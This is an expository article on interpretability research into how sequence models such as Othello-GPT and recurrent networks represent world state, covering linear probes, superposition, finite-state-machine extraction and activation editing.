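# Discrete and distributed representations of the world in sequence models

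## Discrete values and distributed codes

A sequence model is a neural network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence, such as a word, a musical note or a move in a game, from the items before it. Large language models are the best-known example. Whatever produces the sequence usually has a state of its own: a game has a board position, a calendar has a current day, and a random process may have a hidden condition that governs its next output. The network is trained only on the sequence, but many sequence models come to hold information about this state. Researchers disagree about the form the information takes. It might consist of separate states, like the settings of a switch, or of smoothly varying quantities. Single neurons or patterns across hundreds of neurons might carry it.

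### Othello and Othello-GPT

The board game Othello has become a standard test case because a short program can compute the true state of the board after every move. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, starting with Black. The four central squares begin with two discs of each colour. Each move must enclose at least one opposing disc in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another of the mover's colour, and the enclosed discs then change colour. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

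Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on transcripts of such games. Each transcript lists the players' moves in order, using a vocabulary of 60 squares because the four central squares never receive a move. The larger of two training sets held 20 million games of random legal moves, and the network's only task was to predict the next move. After training, its top prediction on new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorisation cannot explain this result, because another copy, trained without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible openings, still erred only 0.02% of the time on games absent from its training.

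To move legally, a player has to track which squares are empty and who owns the rest. The transcript gives only the square where each disc was placed, and later moves may flip that disc several times.

### Reading an activation

A transformer turns each item of the sequence into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and its layers then transform that vector. The vector that the network holds at one layer and one position of the sequence is an activation. In Othello-GPT it has 512 numbers. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

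x′ = x + (the outputs of the attention heads)

x″ = x′ + (the output of the MLP)

Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. Because this vector is a sum, a researcher can split it into the contributions of each part that added to it.

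To find out whether an activation contains some piece of information, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that takes the activation as input and predicts a chosen variable, such as the state of square C4. A linear probe computes softmax(Wx). It forms one weighted sum of the activation's numbers for each possible answer, and softmax converts the sums into probabilities. A nonlinear probe computes softmax(W₁ReLU(W₂x)). Its hidden layer, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, lets it detect patterns that no weighted sum captures. On Othello-GPT, the two kinds of probe gave very different results until Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs from black and white to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is.

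An accurate probe shows that a network's activations contain some information, but most people mean more than that by "represents". Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, illustrates the difference with a hypothetical network that has one neuron for every pair of colour and shape. A linear probe can detect red perfectly by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, although nothing in the network represents red by itself. Many accounts therefore also require the system to use the information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a version by Harding (2023), in which the system must use the information to perform its task.

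Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, turn the two requirements into a definition. A feature is linearly represented at a given layer if some weighted sum of the activation, plus a constant, predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. The network uses that representation if a specified change to the activation, called an intervention, produces the matching change in the output. In Othello-GPT, one would alter the activation so that C4 reads as "yours" instead of "mine" and then check whether the predicted moves are legal on the altered board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, add that the representation should not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task. A simple check is to probe an untrained network, since even random weights preserve some of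 the input.

### Two questions in one phrase

The terms "discrete" and "continuous" describe the variable being represented, while "local" and "distributed" describe the code that represents it. An Othello square is discrete because it has three possible values and nothing between them, whereas a latitude or a probability is continuous because its intermediate values are also meaningful. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) gave the definitions of local and distributed representations that are still in use, in *Distributed Representations*. A local representation gives each entity its own computing element, whereas a distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many elements for each entity, and each element helps represent many entities.

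The four combinations all occur:

| | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete variable | A letter of the alphabet, with one unit per letter | A speech sound, as a pattern over units for phonetic features |
| Continuous variable | The position of a dot, with one unit per small separate zone | The position of a dot, as a pattern over units with large overlapping zones |

NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg built to pronounce written English, represents discrete values in both a local and a distributed code. Smolensky (1990) used it to illustrate the distinction in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. At the input, one unit switches on for the letter present and the others in its group stay off. At the output, the vowel in "we" is represented as front = 1, tensed = 1, back = 0, nasal = 0 and so on, and the unit for "front"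 is also used for many other sounds. The output code is therefore distributed, but the variable it represents is discrete because there are finitely many speech sounds.

For continuous values, Hinton and colleagues asked how accurately a fixed number of units can locate a dot in a plane. If 100 units each cover a separate zone in a ten-by-ten grid, a dot crossing the plane passes through only ten distinguishable positions. With separate zones in k dimensions, accuracy grows as the kth root of the number of units. If the zones are instead large circles that overlap at random, the pattern of active units changes each time the dot crosses the edge of any circle. Accuracy is then proportional to n·r^(k−1), where n is the number of units and r is the radius of the zones. For a feature with six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies accuracy by 2⁵, or 32, although each unit alone locates the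 feature less precisely. They call this coarse coding. It fails when many dots are close together, because each zone then contains several dots and the pattern no longer shows which ones are present.

They extended the idea to separate items by giving each unit a set of items instead of a zone, so that the active units together identify the item their sets share. An Othello square could have one unit for "empty or mine", one for "mine or yours" and one for "empty or yours". If the first two are active, the square is mine.

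The term "distributed" covers more than one kind of code, and Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, called the pair of terms a poor description of neural coding. In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe proposed four example codes for coloured shapes, ranging from local to highly distributed. Olah argues that this apparent scale mixes two strategies, composition and superposition. With four colours and four shapes, a fully local code needs 16 neurons, one for each pair. Composition needs eight, one for each colour and each shape, so a red square activates both "red" and "square". At the highly distributed extreme, which Olah counts as superposition, four neurons are enough because each of the 16 pairs gets an arbitrary on-off pattern, but a weighted sum can then no longer pick out most colours or shapes. There is a trade-off between the strategies, since m on-off neurons can represent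 either m features that combine freely or a number of items exponential in m that never occur together.

### One square in three codes

A single Othello square, with the values empty, mine and yours, shows how much freedom a network has. The simplest code gives each value a neuron:

empty = (1, 0, 0), mine = (0, 1, 0), yours = (0, 0, 1)

The same three values can also be directions spread over more neurons, here four:

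empty = (1, 1, 1, 1), mine = (1, −1, 1, −1), yours = (1, 1, −1, −1)

The dot product of the activation with each pattern, found by multiplying the two number by number and adding the products, shows the square's state. A square that is mine gives 4 for "mine" and 0 for the other two, because the three patterns are perpendicular. The second neuron alone cannot distinguish an empty square from one that is yours, since it is 1 in both cases. There is room for one more perpendicular pattern, (1, −1, −1, 1), which could record whether the neighbouring square is occupied. If the square is mine and its neighbour is occupied, the activation is the sum of the two patterns, (2, −2, 0, 0). The dot products are then 4 for "mine", 4 for "neighbour occupied" and 0 for the other two.

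This code is distributed across neurons, but it is as local as the first when measured by directions, since each value still has its own independent dimension. Olah therefore regards a merely rotated local code as distributed only in a trivial sense. Whether neurons or directions are the right measure depends on the part of the network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the residual stream has no privileged basis: one could rotate all its vectors, undo the rotation in the weights that read them, and have a model that behaves identically, with different numbers in every position. In an MLP, a function such as ReLU acts on each number separately and makes the individual neurons special, so it makes sense to ask whether one neuron stands for one thing.

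In the third code the values are points on a curve, for instance a circle:

empty = (1, 0), mine = (−0.5, 0.87), yours = (−0.5, −0.87)

Two numbers are enough here because a square always has exactly one of the three values. A dot product still identifies the right value, because it gives 1 for that value and −0.5 for each of the others. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) fitted vectors for the three values in Othello-GPT and also needed two dimensions. One dimension separated empty from occupied squares, and the other separated the two players.

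The circle shows a problem with the word "discrete". Its points form a continuous line, and so do the possible values of any neuron, since activations are vectors of real numbers whatever they represent. Computers do store these numbers with finite precision, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) builds a formal theory on the fact that every variable inside a network is ultimately a string of bits. But 512 numbers of 16 bits each allow 2^8192 different activations, and this is equally true of a network that tracks a temperature. To distinguish one network from another, "discrete" has to refer to something else. It could mean that activations from many games gather in three clusters with empty space between them. It could also mean that later layers treat all vectors near one cluster alike and switch abruptly somewhere on the way to the next, or that the network's outputs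 fit a description with finitely many states, whatever the geometry inside. A network can have one of these properties without another. For example, no Othello game contains a square that is half mine, so clusters could appear simply because the data contain nothing in between, even if later layers would respond smoothly to an activation placed halfway.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Much current research assumes that networks use codes of the second kind, with directions. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In the formulation of Elhage and colleagues, each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and a network in which several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on holds the activation

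x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The features may be complicated functions of the input; only the step from features to activation has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues argue that a linear step is likely because a neuron starts by computing a weighted sum, so it can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step. Other arrangements would take several layers to decode.

In the formula, a strength may be discrete, taking only the values 0 and 1 for a disc that is absent or present, or it may take any value in a range. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists both kinds among its positive findings, from the Othello board to the latitude and longitude of places. It also lists exceptions, such as the days of the week, which are represented on a circle. These exceptions refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions. The weak version is that some features are directions.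 Lee and colleagues object that no result could refute this version, since any counterexample can be excluded from the "some". They propose stating the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of data at a time. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of claims, which differ in what counts as the same representation.

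A sum of directions also doesn't record which value is in which place. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, use the sequence 2, 1, 7 as an example. Adding one vector for each number gives the same result as for 2, 7, 1. Giving every combination of number and place its own vector solves this problem but requires many more vectors, and nothing in them shows that "7 in second place" and "7 in third place" are related. An Othello board, with 64 squares and three possible states for each, would need 64 × 3 = 192 directions. Smolensky designed tensor product representations to preserve the relation by building each vector from one for the place and one for its content.

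### Superposition

A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions. A language model presumably needs far more features than that, and superposition is the idea that it stores them along nearly perpendicular directions. For any fixed tolerance, the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with d. Two random unit vectors in 512 dimensions typically have a dot product of magnitude about 1/√512, or 0.04, where 0 is perpendicular and 1 is identical.

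Superposition causes interference between features. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72° apart. If one feature is present with strength 1, the dot products are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for the two opposite. ReLU removes the negative values and a modest threshold removes the 0.31s. But if two features that are not neighbours are present together, the dot product is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 for each and 0.62 for the absent feature between them, so superposition works only if such coincidences are rare.

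In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how rare features must be for a linear probe to read them accurately. Each feature has one direction along which the network writes it and another along which the probe reads it. The reading for feature i is its own strength plus an error from the other features present. Each of them contributes its strength times the dot product of its writing direction with the reading direction of i. If at most k features are present at once, with strengths of at most 1, and every such dot product is below ε/k, the total error stays below ε. Random directions achieve this for m features once the number of dimensions is of the order of k² log m. Garg and colleagues also proved that no other choice of directions does much better for a linear probe. A nonlinear probe needs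 only about k log(m/k) dimensions. A network can therefore write features linearly in too few dimensions for a linear probe to recover them.

The Othello board puts little pressure of this kind on Othello-GPT, because the board's 192 directions fit easily into the model's 512 dimensions. At two dimensions per square, 128 would be enough.

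## Extracting finite state machines from trained networks

In the early 1990s, researchers tried to find out what a network had learned by rewriting it as a finite state machine, which has a finite set of discrete states and a fixed rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. The machine begins in a starting state and accepts a string if reading it leaves the machine in one of the states designated as accepting. For example, two states are enough to recognise strings that repeat ab, such as abab. The symbol a leads from the first state to the second, b leads back, and anything else is an error. A language, meaning a set of strings, is regular if some finite state machine accepts exactly its members. The legal games of Othello form a regular language because the number of possible boards is finite, though enormous.

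The networks of that time were recurrent. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a single activation h, in the simplest design by

h′ = tanh(Uh + Vx)

Here x is a vector for the new symbol, U and V are learned weights, and tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. The network's whole memory of the string is in h, so h is the natural place to look for the state of a machine.

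### From activations to a machine

The extraction methods differ in detail but share four steps. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, describe a simple version:

1. Run the trained network on many strings. After every symbol, record the activation and whether the network accepts the string so far.
2. Quantise the activations. The k-means algorithm sorts them into k clusters, here 20, by assigning each activation to the nearest of k centres. Each cluster becomes a state, and it is accepting if most of its activations are.
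3. Record the transitions. For each cluster and each symbol, find the clusters that the activations moved to next, and take the most common one as the next state.
4. Minimise the machine by merging states that no future input can tell apart.

The last step starts with two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting states. If a symbol sends some members of a group to one group and the rest to another, the group splits. When no group splits further, the groups are the states of the smallest machine for that language.

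### Kolen's objections

*Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1993) argued that this procedure can return a machine that the network does not implement. In automata theory, two states are the same if and only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Step 4 follows this definition, but step 2 groups activations by distance, and nearby activations may lead to different outputs later.

One of Kolen's examples is a system that repeatedly replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x). It outputs A if x is below 0.5 and B if it is above. Starting from 0.300 and from 0.301, the system gives the same letters for seven steps. On the eighth, the two values are 0.448 and 0.719, so the outputs differ. Kolen found the same behaviour in a recurrent network with three neurons. A thousand activations that started inside a ball of radius 0.01 fell on both sides of the output boundary by the seventh step, and after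 fifty steps they had spread over the whole region that the network visits. A cluster containing those thousand points would have no single next state, and smaller clusters would only delay the split. It is very hard to tell from its outputs alone whether such a system is a random machine with few states or a deterministic one with many.

Kolen's second objection is that the choice of regions helps decide which kind of machine the researcher finds. Imagine a white dot on a bicycle wheel that turns at constant speed. At regular intervals, an observer writes r if the dot is on the right and l if it is on the left. If the wheel makes an eighth of a turn between observations, the record is rrrrllll, over and over. Slower wheels give longer runs, but a run of r's and the run of l's after it always differ in length by at most one. A large collection of wheels with different speeds therefore produces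 the language

rⁿlⁿ, rⁿlⁿ⁺¹, rⁿ⁺¹lⁿ for every n above 0

No finite state machine can recognise this language, because the machine would have to store n, which has no upper limit. The language is context-free, so a machine with a stack can recognise it, for instance by adding an item for each r and removing one for each l.

Suppose the observer divides the circle into three equal regions, r, c and l. The wheel that gave rrrrllll now gives rrrcccll, and the collection produces all strings of r's, c's and l's in which the three counts differ by at most one. A single stack is no longer enough, because comparing the c's with the r's empties it before the l's arrive. The language now belongs to a more complex class, the context-sensitive languages, although the wheels turn exactly as before. Kolen concluded that the researcher's bias makes a continuous system equivalent to a finite state machine.

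However, the example depends on having a collection of wheels. A single wheel that makes an eighth of a turn each time repeats the same eight letters under either division, so a machine with eight states can reproduce them.

### Casey's theorem

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a network that robustly performs a finite-state computation must organise its activation space to mimic the states of the minimal machine. Robust means that small disturbances do not disrupt the computation. Each state of the machine then has its own region of activation space. These regions do not overlap, and each contains at least a small ball of activations.

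These regions satisfy the definition of state that Kolen used. A region can include every activation from which the network would give the same outputs as the machine started in the corresponding state. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, part of an online text on recurrent networks, spells out the conditions for a network to behave as a given machine. The central one is

f(X₁) ⊆ X₂

where X₁ and X₂ are the regions for two states, and f is the network's update for a symbol that takes the machine from the first state to the second. Every activation in X₁ must land somewhere in X₂. The regions need not be compact or far apart, and parts of the space may belong to no state.

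A related result is that recurrent networks with noise in their activations can perform only finite-state computations. Casey (1998) gave a repaired argument for this in *Correction to Proof*. Intuitively, tanh confines the activations to a bounded box, and noise makes any two activations that are too close indistinguishable, so only finitely many distinguishable regions fit in the box.

Casey and Kolen can both be right because Casey's theorem is conditional. If a network robustly implements a machine, the regions exist, and a fine enough grid over the activation space will recover the machine. Nearby activations may drift apart, provided they always land in the same region. Kolen argues that finding clusters does not show that the network meets this condition.

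Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, tested the condition directly. They trained networks with two recurrent neurons on examples from the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark of regular languages with two symbols. They then applied the splitting procedure of step 4 to the activation space, starting from the division between accepting and rejecting activations, first on a grid of 200 × 200 points and then on one of 500 × 500. If a network implements a finite state machine, the number of states should settle as the grid becomes finer. The first network gave two states on both grids, but the second gave 341 on the coarser grid and 881 on the finer one, which suggests that its language was not regular.

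Only two of the seven networks behaved as finite state machines once they had learned their training examples. Two more did so after further training, and the other three did not even after 10,000 passes through the data. Between two consecutive passes, one network's weights moved by a total distance of only 0.004, and the largest machine extracted from it shrank from 2,564 states to 4. The training sets were small, and many languages, regular or not, would have fitted them equally well.

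Blair and Pollack also found a network that behaved as a seven-state machine although its activations showed no obvious clusters. Conversely, clusters can appear without any training. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, gave a two-neuron network random weights and fed it strings from the Reber grammar, a small artificial grammar used in psychology experiments. The activations clustered by the grammar's states. This happens because the update for each symbol squeezes the whole space into a smaller region, so activations group by the latest symbol, and within each group by the symbol before it. The last two symbols determine the state in the Reber grammar, so the clusters match its states.

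### Comparing networks with known machines

Larger experiments have since measured how often clusters match states. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks of several designs on 59 regular languages and kept the 1,350 that reached at least 80% accuracy. They knew the minimal machine for each language, so they could label every activation with the true state.

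A linear probe trained on these labels separated the states perfectly in 91% of the networks with one fitting method and in 74% with another. K-means clustering, which does not use the labels, kept all the states apart in only 58% of the networks, even when it could form eight times as many clusters as there were states. Another clustering method succeeded in nearly all the networks, but it formed up to about 1,500 clusters from 2,500 activations, so it did very little grouping. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that clusters mostly correlate with states, but that safety-critical applications should not rely on clustering alone.

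Extra clusters are needed because a network can represent one state with several clusters. A recurrent network built by hand to run a given machine has a separate cluster for each transition, that is, each combination of a state and the symbol read in that state, so a state that several transitions lead to has several clusters. Trained networks also seem to hold several copies of each state. Minimisation removes the duplicates, since they behave alike, and Muškardin and colleagues recovered the true machine this way in the cases with perfect clusters.

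The method of Merrill and Tsilivis first builds a tree with one state for each prefix of the strings in a small sample, so "ab" has states for the empty string, "a" and "ab". It then merges two states if the network classifies both the same way and their activations point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine above 0.99. Merging creates loops, which let the machine handle strings outside the sample. A final minimisation removes any remaining duplicate states. With 300 sample strings, the method found the correct machine for six of the Tomita languages in every run and for the seventh in three runs out of five. The k-means version also succeeded on the first six, but its machine for the seventh classified only 57% of test strings correctly.

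The extracted machine depends on the threshold for merging states, as Kolen's argument would suggest. For the language ab, abab and so on, lowering the required cosine similarity to 0.5 merged so many states that the resulting machine accepted only the empty string.

Merrill and Tsilivis also found that training makes the activations more discrete even after the network has stopped making errors. For one language, the network was equally accurate after 2 and 20 passes through the data, but the correct machine was much easier to extract after 20. For most of the languages, the number of states left after merging also tended to fall as training continued. They suggest that the weights keep growing, which pushes the outputs of tanh towards −1 or 1. In the limit, a network with 100 neurons has at most 2¹⁰⁰ possible activations, so it is a finite state machine. Each state is then a pattern of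 −1s and 1s over all the neurons, so the network can have discrete states and still use a fully distributed code for them.

### Testing transformers by their outputs

At each position, a transformer can attend to its activations at all earlier positions instead of carrying a single vector from one symbol to the next. It therefore has no update rule from which to read off transitions. The behavioural definition of state still applies, because it refers only to inputs and outputs.

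Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned the definition into two tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They first showed that checking only the next move is too weak a test, using a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move on more than 99% of boards. Two boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before their legal moves differ, so a good test needs longer continuations.

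The tests treat a continuation as acceptable to the model if the model gives each of its symbols a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01:

- Compression takes two sequences that lead to the same state. The model should accept the same continuations after both. In practice, the researchers sampled 30 continuations that the model accepted after the first sequence, and a single one that it rejected after the second counted as a failure.
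- Distinction takes two sequences that lead to different states and looks at the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these that the model also accepts after the first and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's own behaviour that are real.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. The state is the current intersection and the destination. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe decoded the current intersection from their activations with at least 91% accuracy. The researchers also tested two versions of Othello-GPT, one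 trained on championship games and the other on random legal games.

| Model | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

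The random-walk model distinguished different states almost perfectly, but in half the cases it treated a single state as two, depending on the route taken to reach it. Minimisation would not remove these duplicates, because they behave differently. By contrast, the Othello model trained on random games behaved almost like the true machine.

The scores also predicted how well the models performed when the researchers changed some of their moves. Replacing 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with other legal ones reduced its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The random-walk model still found a valid route 74% of the time when they replaced three quarters of its turns. In Othello, forcing random moves on 10% of turns reduced the championship model's share of valid games to 5%, while the share for the model trained on random games stayed at 97%.

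Compression is a strict test, and small errors in probability may explain part of the failure. When Vafa and colleagues looked only one turn ahead, the random-walk model scored 100% instead of 50%. The result also depends on the threshold the researcher sets. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticises this sensitivity and proposes a test without a threshold, based on adversarial sequences, which are inputs chosen to provoke errors.

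### Learning new tasks from old states

A network could have the right states for its original task and still not use them for anything else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with an "inductive bias probe", which uses the network's predictions rather than its activations. The researchers assign 0 or 1 at random to each state of the world, briefly train the network to predict these labels from a small set of sequences, then examine its predictions for new sequences. They repeat this with many random assignments. If the network generalises by state, two sequences that lead to the same state should receive the same prediction each time, and sequences that lead to different states should often receive different ones. The probe scores each of these two properties from 0, for an uninformative model, to 1.

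In a simple world where an agent moves left and right among five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, a transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves did not make the network more likely to generalise according to the board position.

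The networks seemed to generalise by which moves were legal next, a coarser property than the full board. All of them were more likely to give two different boards the same label if the boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained another type of network, Mamba, to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves correct. Grouping boards by their next legal moves resembles the first stage of minimisation, before any group has split. This is enough to predict the next move, but it merges boards whose legal moves will differ a few moves later.

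The two tests measure different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the near-perfect scores of the Othello model trained on random games. The 2024 test measures whether a finished network's outputs stay consistent with the true board over long continuations, while the 2025 test measures which distinctions the network picks up most readily when it learns something new. A network that tracks the full board but represents the legal moves more prominently could therefore do well on the 2024 test and poorly on the 2025 one. The networks also differed in quality. In the 2025 experiments, the top prediction on Othello was legal only about 90% of the time, well below the rate for the original Othello-GPT.

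The probe gave a similar result for a world with continuous states. A transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. But when Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, its predictions implied a different formula for each of five groups of solar systems, and none of the formulas was Newton's law.

### How transformers track permutations

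Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined the internals of transformers that had learned to follow a finite state machine. The task was to track the order of three or five objects as a sequence of instructions rearranged them. Each possible order is a state, so there are six states for three objects and 120 for five. The five-object version is a good general test because any finite state machine's task can be converted into it. The researchers trained language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements, with the correct order after each step as the target.

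The obvious method is to update the order one step at a time, as a recurrent network would. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence that any of the models did this. Instead, the models combined neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combined the pairs, and so on:

a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

After l layers, the activation at a position summarises the last 2ˡ rearrangements, so seven layers are enough for 100 of them. In the earlier layers, an activation late in the sequence therefore holds a rule for turning one order into another rather than the current order. Linear probes supported this account, as the share of sequences whose final order they could read grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer. Copying activations from one run into another showed the same pattern.

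Some models also used a shortcut, computing parity in their early layers and using the pairing method for the rest. The parity of a sequence of rearrangements is whether it is equivalent to an even or odd number of swaps. For example, swapping the first two objects of ABC gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA, so the change from ABC to BCA is even. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders.

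In the models with the shortcut, the six possible orders of three objects formed the corners of a triangular prism in activation space. One direction encoded the parity, and three clusters in the perpendicular plane encoded the remaining information. The six orders therefore took up only three dimensions, and each was a combination of a parity and a cluster. In the models without the shortcut, a linear probe could read the parity only in the final layer or not at all. Models with the same design and starting weights could end up in either group, depending only on the order of their training data.

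Neither kind of model fully matched the finite state machine it imitated. The machine works on strings of any length, but the models' accuracy dropped steeply beyond about the training length. In the models with the shortcut, the parity stayed correct on longer strings than the order did.

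## Reading and editing the board in Othello-GPT

The tests of compression and distinction use only a network's outputs. The experiments that made Othello-GPT well known examined its activations and grew out of earlier work on chess. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) trained transformers on chess transcripts and tested them with simple prompts. For example, a prompt can end with the square a piece is leaving, and the model then predicts where that piece will move. The models seemed to track the board, but the prompts could not show what form the information took inside them. To find out, Li and colleagues chose Othello, a simpler game.

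### Black, white or empty

For each of the 64 squares, Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the square was black, white or empty. The probe's input was the model's activation at the latest move, after one of the eight layers. Always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time.

The linear probes did poorly, with an error rate of at least 20% in every layer, not far below the roughly 27% they had on an untrained network. The nonlinear probes reached an error rate of 1.7% after the seventh layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". This would have made the Othello board an important counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

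The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression. Its best nonlinear probe had an error rate of 9.4%, or about six wrong squares per board.

### Editing the board by gradient descent

To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues intervened on its activations and left the input transcript unchanged.

Suppose the aim is to turn one white disc black. Let L be a loss that measures how far the probe's reading of the activation x is from the desired board. In ordinary training, x is fixed and the probe's weights change to reduce L. For the edit, Li and colleagues kept the probe fixed and changed the activation instead:

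x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

The number α sets the size of each step. After several steps, the probe reads the new board from the activation.

Editing one layer is not enough, because attention heads in later layers bring in information from earlier positions in the sequence, which still reflect the old board. In one example, the probe showed the disc back in its original colour one layer after the edit. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activation after the fourth layer, then edited the output of each later layer as it was computed.

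They tested the method on 1,000 positions that can occur in a legal game and 1,000 that cannot. The impossible positions are the harder test, because the network cannot have memorised the right moves for them. If the edited board allowed N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. Without an edit, the network made an average of 2.68 errors on the first set and 2.59 on the second. With the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06, so at most 6% and 3% of the cases had any error.

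The same edit can show which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues changed the squares one at a time and recorded how much the probability of a chosen move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned from players trying to win.

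### Mine, yours or empty

Nanda and colleagues used the same network but changed the labels. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players in turn. If every disc on a board changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same. Predicting them therefore requires information about which discs belong to the player about to move, but not about whether that player is Black or White.

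A linear probe for the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy in a late layer and was already above 90% after the first. In the same tests, a linear probe for "black", "white" and "empty" never exceeded 75%, while a nonlinear one reached 98.7%.

A little algebra explains the difference. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. For a given square, let p be 1 if the disc is mine, −1 if it is yours and 0 if the square is empty. Let c be 1 for a black disc, −1 for a white one and 0 for an empty square. Then c = t × p, which gives four cases for an occupied square:

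| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black (t = 1) | Mine (p = 1) | Black (c = 1) |
| Black (t = 1) | Yours (p = −1) | White (c = −1) |
| White (t = −1) | Mine (p = 1) | White (c = −1) |
| White (t = −1) | Yours (p = −1) | Black (c = 1) |

Suppose the network represents t and p along two directions. A linear probe for colour then needs a weighted sum at + bp + d that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. For the two black cases, the sums are a + b + d and −a − b + d. Both must be positive, so their total, 2d, must be positive. For the two white cases, the sums are a − b + d and −a + b + d. These also total 2d but must both be negative, so no choice of a, b and d works for all four cases.

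If the four cases are equally common, the usual training loss is lowest when a, b and d are all 0, so the trained probe can still identify empty squares but predicts the colour of a disc no better than chance. A probe that identified every empty square and got the colour of discs right half the time would be about 76% accurate, close to what the linear probes scored.

The problem disappears if the probe sees only one player's turns. Then t is constant, and the colour is simply p or −p. It also disappears for a nonlinear probe, because

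t × p = ½(|t + p| − |t − p|)

and ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives the absolute value |x|. Four hidden units are therefore enough to compute the colour from two features that the network represents linearly. The formula also gives 0 for an empty square, as it should. The nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues could have been doing this calculation themselves.

The argument assumes that the network does not also represent colour along a separate direction. Linear probes would have found such a direction, but they did not find one in any layer.

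The network's attention heads also fit the new labels. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained a similar network for *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* and found that nearly all the heads in its third and fourth layers worked this way.

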